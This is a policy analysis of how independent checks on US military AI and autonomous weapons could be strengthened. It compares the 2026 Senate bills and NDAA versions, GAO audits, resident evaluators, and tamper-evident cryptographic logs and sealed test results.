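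Training on cognitive bias is uneven across commands. The inspector general found that the Joint Special Operations Command had written its own course and required it before deployments, while other commands needed clear, standard training. The Joint Staff partly agreed to a recommendation to supply sample materials, saying it already shared some. The Army has stopped funding instructors for its "red team" course, which teaches staff to challenge a plan before an attack, partly so that they don't mistake the target.

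### Monitoring after fielding

Investigations usually cover attacks that somebody has complained about. Monitoring would cover every attack, and might reveal a fault before it killed many people. For the example munition, a monitoring team would record what the software identified in each attack, find out afterwards what was there, and work out the error rate for each software version and type of terrain.

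Detecting that a software update has made a system worse requires pooling results across brigades. Suppose a June update raises the share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles from 1% to 4%. A brigade that makes 50 attacks a month would expect such hits to rise from about one every two months to two a month, which it could easily attribute to chance. An office that saw 1,000 attacks from all brigades would expect an increase from ten to 40, and could order every brigade to return to the May software.

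Congress has created one duty of this kind. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes how the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the heads of intelligence agencies to "track and evaluate performance" of their AI, including its safety and lawfulness. This duty should cover the two agencies most relevant to Minab, since one runs part of Maven and the other keeps the target database, but it may not cover what Centcom's staff do with the results. Toh warns that it could become a box-checking exercise unless agencies turn words like "efficacy" into concrete specifications. The position elsewhere in DOD is less clear, and three of the ten respondents in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their system's outputs.

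An inspector can also examine a command's whole targeting process without waiting for a particular complaint. In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how Southern Command runs its joint targeting cycle, the procedure that leads from choosing targets to assessing the results. The evaluation covers operations around Latin America, not the war in Iran.

All monitoring depends on someone finding out what an attack hit, and the cuts to the civilian harm offices have made that harder. In May Cooper said the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) noted that the abandoned database could have helped. Cooper also said he knew of only one active civilian casualty investigation, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions in Iran. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents there, some of which may be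 Israeli strikes or mistaken reports. Until someone investigates them, DOD cannot calculate how often its targeting goes wrong, with or without AI.

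## Strengthening independent verification

DOD officials carry out nearly all current checks, and outsiders mostly work from records that DOD chooses to release to them. Proposals to change this include new laws, resident inspectors and some fairly simple cryptography. To judge each proposal, it helps to ask who checks the claim, what they can see, and what happens if the claim turns out to be false.

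### Four bills and two versions of the NDAA

Democratic senators introduced four relevant bills within a week in June 2026. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June, and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. According to Arms Control Today, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act the same day. The House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 NDAA also address autonomous weapons.

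| Proposal | Who checks | What they can see | What happens if the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coons–Reed | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | DOD's internal records | DOD may not field the system, but need not tell Congress why |
| HALO Act | Three senior officials, then the Secretary | Internal records, including new targeting logs | DOD must stop using the system, with a possible loophole |
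| Gillibrand | DOD for most systems, Congress for the most autonomous weapons | Congress sees summaries and a classified annex | The weapon stays banned |
| Kelly | DOT&E | Test results, including attempts to fool the weapon | DOD may not field the weapon |
| Senate NDAA | Largely as in Coons–Reed | Also targeting records and a collection of incident reports | Largely as in Coons–Reed |
| House NDAA | DOD, under rules that it writes | Whatever those rules provide | Whatever those rules provide |

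None of this is law yet, and none of the four bills appears to have had a vote of its own. The House passed its NDAA in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its version in June by 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026), but that version stalled on 14 July, when a motion to end debate on taking it up got 50 votes, ten fewer than it needed. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists no action after 27 July.

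Congress does not seem to have passed a final fiscal 2027 NDAA as of early December. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the NDAA by its Senate bill number, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists only House texts. Congress passed last year's act in December, so a late agreement is possible. Otherwise, all these bills will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Coons–Reed bill would probably get another hearing, because Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which his party will then control.

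### What Coons and Reed would change

The Coons–Reed bill matters most because the Senate committee, with Republican support, largely based its own text on it. The bill would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so that a Secretary could no longer drop those parts by memo. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would have to verify a weapon before DOD begins a prototype and again before fielding. The first of these checks would come earlier than the directive requires.

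The same duty would apply to any "artificial intelligence capability", which the bill does not define. The term could cover the recognition software in the version of the example munition that waits for a soldier's decision, which needs no senior review today. It is less clear whether the term would cover Maven. The bill mentions the judgment of analysts as well as commanders, which suggests that it would. But the bill also exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", and DOD could rely on those words to exclude Maven.

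The bill is weakest on independence. Under the directive, three officials must approve a weapon before development and three before fielding. Under the bill, a single Under Secretary would verify it before development and would only have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The bill does not repeal the directive, so DOD could keep the other signatures, but the new law would not require them. This Under Secretary is also DOD's chief technology officer, has supervised the CDAO since August 2025, and runs the effort to remove "barriers" to adopting AI. A conscientious Under Secretary might still refuse a bad weapon, but the verification would be an internal sign-off, grade 2 on the scale of evidence, by the official with perhaps the most to gain from fast adoption.

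DOT&E would provide a more independent check. It would have to ensure that every covered system works under realistic conditions against an adapting enemy, no matter how the services bought it, so programmes in the middle tier of acquisition could no longer avoid its oversight. But the bill does not require the Under Secretary to wait for DOT&E's findings, let DOT&E stop a weapon, or provide any money. DOT&E has already lost most of its staff, and Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

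Each verification would last three years, whereas approvals under the directive have no fixed end date. The example munition would get 36 software updates in that time. A "substantially similar variant" of a verified system would also count as verified. Read strictly, this means comparing each update with the version the Under Secretary verified, not with last month's version. That would prevent dozens of small changes from gradually producing a different weapon under the old approval. But the bill does not specify who makes the comparison or how similar a variant must be.

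The Under Secretary, who verifies the weapon, could also "temporarily waive" the updated legal review required before fielding, in response to a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The clause allows this "for longer than one year", which is probably a drafting slip for "no longer than". As written, it sets no upper limit. Coons and Reed do not require notice to Congress of such a waiver. DOD might argue that its existing duty to report waivers does not apply, because that duty covers waivers under the directive and this one would come from a statute.

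The exemptions raise further problems. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden attacks on them. The bill exempts supervised weapons that intercept such attacks anywhere, as long as they aim at equipment. It also exempts a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if three conditions hold:

- The Secretary has reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives.
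- The Secretary has told the defence committees how DOD intends to use it.
- No defence committee objects within 30 days.

A single committee could block the exemption, and this power is the only real outside check in the bill. It might not survive in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that overturning an executive decision requires a law, which one chamber of Congress cannot pass alone. The bill's testing rules would not apply to exempt weapons, although the directive's testing rules still would.

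Finally, the Secretary would report to the defence committees by 31 January each year until 2037, long after the present yearly lists of autonomous weapons end. The report would only have to cover "the administration of this section" and, unlike the present lists, would not have to name any weapon, so a short letter might satisfy the bill.

### The HALO, Gillibrand and Kelly bills

The HALO Act would keep the directive's three approving officials and make their joint verification a legal duty. A changed weapon would need a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings "materially" differed from those the officials had approved. The bill would also solve a problem that troubled GAO's auditors, the changing meaning of Responsible AI, by requiring consistency with the AI Ethical Principles and the 2022 implementation plan as they stood on 1 January 2025. DOD could then redefine the term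 in a memo without changing what the statute requires.

The bill would also require records that investigators of strikes now lack. Weapons that use AI to choose, rank or recommend targets, including semi-autonomous ones, would have to record data on target selection, the software's logic and the operator's actions, in enough detail for a review after the attack. But the rule excludes systems that are not weapons and systems that only identify possible targets. Investigators of another strike like the one on the school in Minab might therefore get no new records from Maven.

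The HALO Act would require the Secretary, about a year after enactment, to attest in writing which of the covered weapons in use comply with it, and to "immediately cease all use" of the others. No other bill has such a severe consequence for weapons already in service. Yet the same clause also allows the Secretary to justify "continued use" of a weapon while DOD fixes it, and the two provisions seem hard to reconcile. DOD would also be judging its own weapons, and in wartime the Secretary would be strongly tempted to find that a useful weapon complied rather than withdraw it.

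Gillibrand's bill would move the most important decision outside DOD. It would ban autonomous weapons, except for some defensive and non-lethal ones, but still allow semi-autonomous weapons. DOD could ask the armed services committees to authorise any other autonomous weapon, but could field it only after Congress passed a joint resolution naming the weapon and its missions. The authorisation would expire after three years.

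The two versions of the example munition would take different routes:

1. For the version that picks its own targets, DOD would have to explain in a classified annex why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job. DOD's General Counsel would have to certify that the intended use was lawful. If Congress did nothing, the munition would stay out of service.
2. For the version that waits for a soldier, DOD would have to certify to the defence committees, at least 30 days before fielding, that it qualified as semi-autonomous. The certification would summarise the legal review and the tests.

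The second route would close the gap in current reporting law for weapons that the Army calls semi-autonomous, but members of Congress would still see mostly DOD's summaries, which are grade 4 evidence. The first route would give them real power, but also a task they are not well equipped to do. The bill's ten-hour limit on Senate debate on a resolution would help, but Congress could still easily reject a good munition for political reasons, or approve a bad one because a factory is in an influential member's state.

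Gillibrand's bill would also require an official at the level of Under Secretary or above to confirm in writing that DOD had tested software used to support lethal targeting, obtained a legal review and arranged for logs. Congress would normally get notice 15 days before DOD first used a new category of such software, but one notice might cover many programs if DOD defined the category broadly. Suppliers of the most advanced models would have to report security breaches within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within seven days. These reports would not reveal unlawful use, which a supplier usually cannot see.

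Kelly's bill gives the job to DOT&E, the most independent of the four checkers inside DOD. The bill would bar any weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision from entering service until DOT&E had certified it, following a test in which a team tried to jam, deceive or manipulate it. DOD would have to test the weapon again after any significant software update or change of surroundings. DOT&E would also have to publish its standards for testing AI in weapons within 18 months. Outsiders could then at least judge whether the tests were demanding, even if the results stayed secret.

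DOT&E still answers to the Secretary, so its certification would be grade 3 evidence. The certification also covers only weapons that work without supervision. If the maker of the example munition added a video link and a stop button, the Army could argue that DOT&E no longer had to certify it, even if the soldier had very little time to press the button.

### What the two chambers wrote

The Senate committee's NDAA text combines much of Coons–Reed with substantial parts of Kelly's bill. Arms Control Today reports that systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and that DOD would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly modelled this on aviation safety reporting, in which pilots report near misses so that others can learn from them. Such reports could reveal that the example munition had begun to lock on to tractors before it hit one.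 It is unclear whether the committee also accepted the rule that would let DOT&E stop a weapon.

The House text leaves much more to DOD. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a section that directs DOD to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* adds that this includes operational planning and target development, so Maven would almost certainly be covered. The House text is clearer than Coons and Reed about which software needs rules, but it does much less to require anyone outside DOD to check compliance.

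According to Basumallik and colleagues, DOD would have a year to make the update and would need procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. With a name, an investigator would at least know whom to interview. The commentary also notes that the Senate text does not mention the directive's existing waiver. If that text became law, DOD and Congress might disagree about whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive the senior review.

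### Rigidity, delay and obsolescence

Putting technical rules into a statute is risky because software changes monthly, while Congress usually revises defence law once a year. A definition that suits today's drones may not suit a swarm that divides decisions among its members, and troops could lose the use of a valuable weapon while lawyers argue over whether the definition covers it.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest keeping a power to waive rules that prove too rigid, and an expiry date one or two years after enactment. Congress would then have to review the rules, and DOD could explain which ones had caused trouble. This approach works well for technical details, such as the definition of a variant, but less well for the duty to get approval or keep records. If the whole Coons–Reed system lapsed after two years, it would end before the first three-year verification did, and an unrelated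 budget dispute could prevent its renewal. Congress could instead let only the definitions expire and keep the duties in force.

Laws that specify who signs and what records they keep also become outdated more slowly than laws that set performance limits. A rule requiring DOT&E to hold a test report for the current software would make sense for almost any weapon, but a maximum error rate of 1 in 1,000 might be too strict for a weapon used in empty desert and far too lenient for one used near a school.

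The objection that retesting would cause delays is harder to answer. If DOD had ten munitions with monthly updates, and half the updates counted as significant, Kelly's bill would require 60 rounds of retesting a year. That is probably too much for DOT&E's remaining staff to do by hand. Automated tests could handle most routine updates overnight and leave the unusual ones to staff, but somebody would have to build and maintain those tests. If Congress gives DOT&E a veto without more staff, the result will be either long delays or careless certification.

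### Audits, evaluators and disclosure by staff

Congress could strengthen verification considerably without defining an autonomous weapon. GAO audits military AI when legislators ask, and it usually examines management. Congress could pass a standing mandate requiring GAO to examine a random sample of weapons and targeting systems every year, and requiring DOD to hand over the approvals, test reports and written exemptions within a fixed time. Congress would also have to state that the exceptions in GAO's access law do not apply to these records.

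The sample could be small. Suppose DOD has 60 armed systems that find targets by themselves and has put six in the wrong category. Auditors who choose ten at random have a 68% chance of picking at least one of the six. If nobody corrects the errors and the auditors draw a new sample each year for three years, the chance rises to 97%. Sampling works only if the list of 60 is complete, so auditors would need to compare it with budgets and contracts.

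GAO would provide grade 5 evidence, but it could not order DOD to fix anything. Congress could withhold money for further purchases of a weapon until DOD had dealt with a serious finding. DOD would probably resist showing auditors its legal opinions, since lawyers may write less frankly for a larger audience. As a compromise, DOD could disclose each opinion's date, conclusion and conditions, and the software version it covers, but not the reasoning.

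Some questions need specialists who can rerun a test or examine a model. Congress could fund evaluators with security clearances from universities, national laboratories or nonprofits, but the money should not come from the office they check. Hegseth's 2025 order ended the Institute for Defense Analyses's support for DOT&E, which shows how easily DOD can dismiss outside experts. White House guidance from 2024, since rescinded, provided for evaluations by an "independent reviewing authority" and for ways to report wrongdoing. Toh points out, however, that agencies had sweeping discretion to waive its safeguards.

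Staff often know about a fault before any auditor does. Kelly's bill would let operators report doubts about a weapon's reliability or its controls without fear of reprisal. The HALO Act goes further by providing for anonymous complaints and procedures for investigating them, but it withdraws confidentiality for "significant misconduct, including violations of law". The sponsors may have meant only that people cannot hide their own crimes by reporting them, but an analyst who had seen an unlawful strike could reasonably read the clause as a warning to keep quiet. Congress should clarify it and let staff take classified complaints directly to people with security clearances at GAO or on the committees.

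The easiest reform would be for DOD to publish a yearly count of its reviews. To use invented figures, it might report 14 weapons submitted, 11 approved, two refused, one waived and 37 exempt. Outsiders would learn whether the senior review ever blocks a weapon, and committee staff could compare the public numbers with their secret lists. Publishing the count a year late would largely address a possible DOD objection that disclosing even a single waiver in wartime could reveal an urgent programme.

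### Resident evaluators

Two practices outside defence offer partial precedents. Banking regulators station examiners inside large banks and can require the banks to show them records all year round. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested models from some AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, around the time of their release, but it can do so only with the company's agreement.

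The terms of evaluators' access would matter a great deal. An organisation that could veto their report might suppress any criticism. If it could only remove specific secrets, readers would still learn the conclusion but might be unable to check much of the reasoning behind it.

DOD could combine the two practices. Six cleared evaluators might work beside the team that runs Maven, attend its meetings, read its test results and choose what to investigate. DOD could remove secrets from their public report but could not change the conclusions. Several features would not transfer:

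- **Consent.** AI companies choose whether to admit METR. Congress would need to give evaluators a legal right to stay, as bank examiners have, or DOD could end the arrangement after the first bad report.
- **Clearances.** DOD could remove an evaluator by withdrawing a clearance or refusing access to one programme. An agency outside DOD would have to decide disputes over access.
- **Redactions.** Much more of Maven's evidence is secret, so narrow redactions could soon become wide ones. The defence committees should get the full report, with the reason for each deletion.
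- **Scale.** Six people can get to know one company. DOD has hundreds of AI projects, so evaluators would have to concentrate on those involved in the use of force.
- **Subject.** Studying a model does not reveal what a commander knew before a strike. The evaluators would also need access to operational records, which DOD would guard more closely than its software.

Working inside an organisation for years also tends to make inspectors sympathetic to it. Rotating them every two years or so would help, although each new team would take time to learn the system.

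### Fingerprints, logs and sealed results

Some checks could rely on cryptography instead of trust in whoever keeps the files. The methods are old and need little computing power. They all use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

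To tie a review to one version of the example munition, the Army would first put the munition's recognition model, target list, time limit and other settings into one package and compute the package's fingerprint. The testers, the lawyer and the approving officials would each write that fingerprint into their documents. When a soldier switched the munition on, it would compute the fingerprint again, send it to the control station, and arm only if the fingerprint was on the approved list. After an attack, an investigator would compare the fingerprint in the log with the one in the test report.

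A match would prove that the munition was running the software officials had approved, provided nobody had tampered with the part that computes the fingerprint. It would not prove that the tests were good or that the software was safe. The fingerprint would have to cover the settings, because otherwise someone could unlock the autonomous mode without changing the fingerprint. Correcting a spelling mistake alters the fingerprint as thoroughly as replacing the whole model, so a mismatch would not show how much had changed. Somebody would still have to judge whether the June update needed a new review.

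**Making logs hard to alter.** Each log entry would include the fingerprint of the entry before it. If *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint of entry *n* is *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*). Changing entry 40 would change its fingerprint and therefore every later one. An insider with control of the whole log could recalculate them all, so the control station would also send the latest fingerprint to GAO every day. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the attacks, but GAO could use it to detect any later change to that day's entries.

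For the example munition, the entries could record the picture, the software's confidence, the soldier's answer and how many seconds it took. An investigator could prove that nobody had edited the entries after the daily deposit. The log would not show whether the entries were accurate when they were made, whether the soldier thought about the picture, or whether the vehicle was really a tank.

Log entries may also be missing, because the munition destroys itself and an enemy may jam its radio. Counting munitions can help investigators find these gaps. If a brigade received 200 munitions, has 140 left and can produce logs for only 52 of the other 60, eight are unaccounted for. Jamming may be the reason, but investigators can ask the brigade about them.

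**Sealing test results.** DOD could keep a test report secret and still be able to prove later that it did not rewrite the report after an accident. The testers would add a long random number *r* to the report, compute the hash *c* = *H*(report, *r*), and give *c* to GAO on the day they finished. They would keep the report and *r* themselves. Years later, DOD could show both to a cleared investigator, who would recompute the hash and compare it with *c*. Without the random number, someone who knew that a short report contained only an error rate could discover the rate by hashing every plausible value until one matched *c*.

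If the munition hit a tractor in September, the sealed report could prove what the testers had written in May, including whether they had reported testing it in farmland, but not that they had measured correctly. They might also have sealed a good report and a bad one, planning to open only the good one. To prevent this, DOD would register each test with GAO before starting it and seal exactly one result per test, even if it abandoned the test. Sealing each chapter separately would let DOD reveal the list of test sites without revealing the munition's weaknesses.

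Somebody must also have the power to demand that DOD unseal a report. Congress could require DOD to do so when a committee asks, when an investigation finds that a strike probably harmed civilians, or after a fixed number of years. Without such a rule, DOD could keep an embarrassing report sealed forever, or lose the random number.

None of these methods would reveal a target signature or slow a commander in battle. The difficult part would be getting the Army, the supplier and the intelligence agencies to use compatible records, and finding an outside office to hold the deposits.

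### The talks in Geneva

Other countries could see these American records only if the United States agreed to share them. At the United Nations in Geneva, a group of government experts has been working on elements of a possible international agreement on autonomous weapons. Governments disagree about whether the agreement should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

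It is not clear whether the experts will consider verification. Inspectors can count missiles and launchers, but two munitions with the same body and warhead may differ only in a setting that determines whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A foreign inspector would have to examine the software to tell them apart, and few armed forces would allow that.

States might more readily agree to publish counts of their own reviews, or to keep tamper-evident logs for their own auditors. Even if they were nonbinding, these modest commitments might help a checker more than a binding treaty that required "appropriate" human control but not record-keeping.
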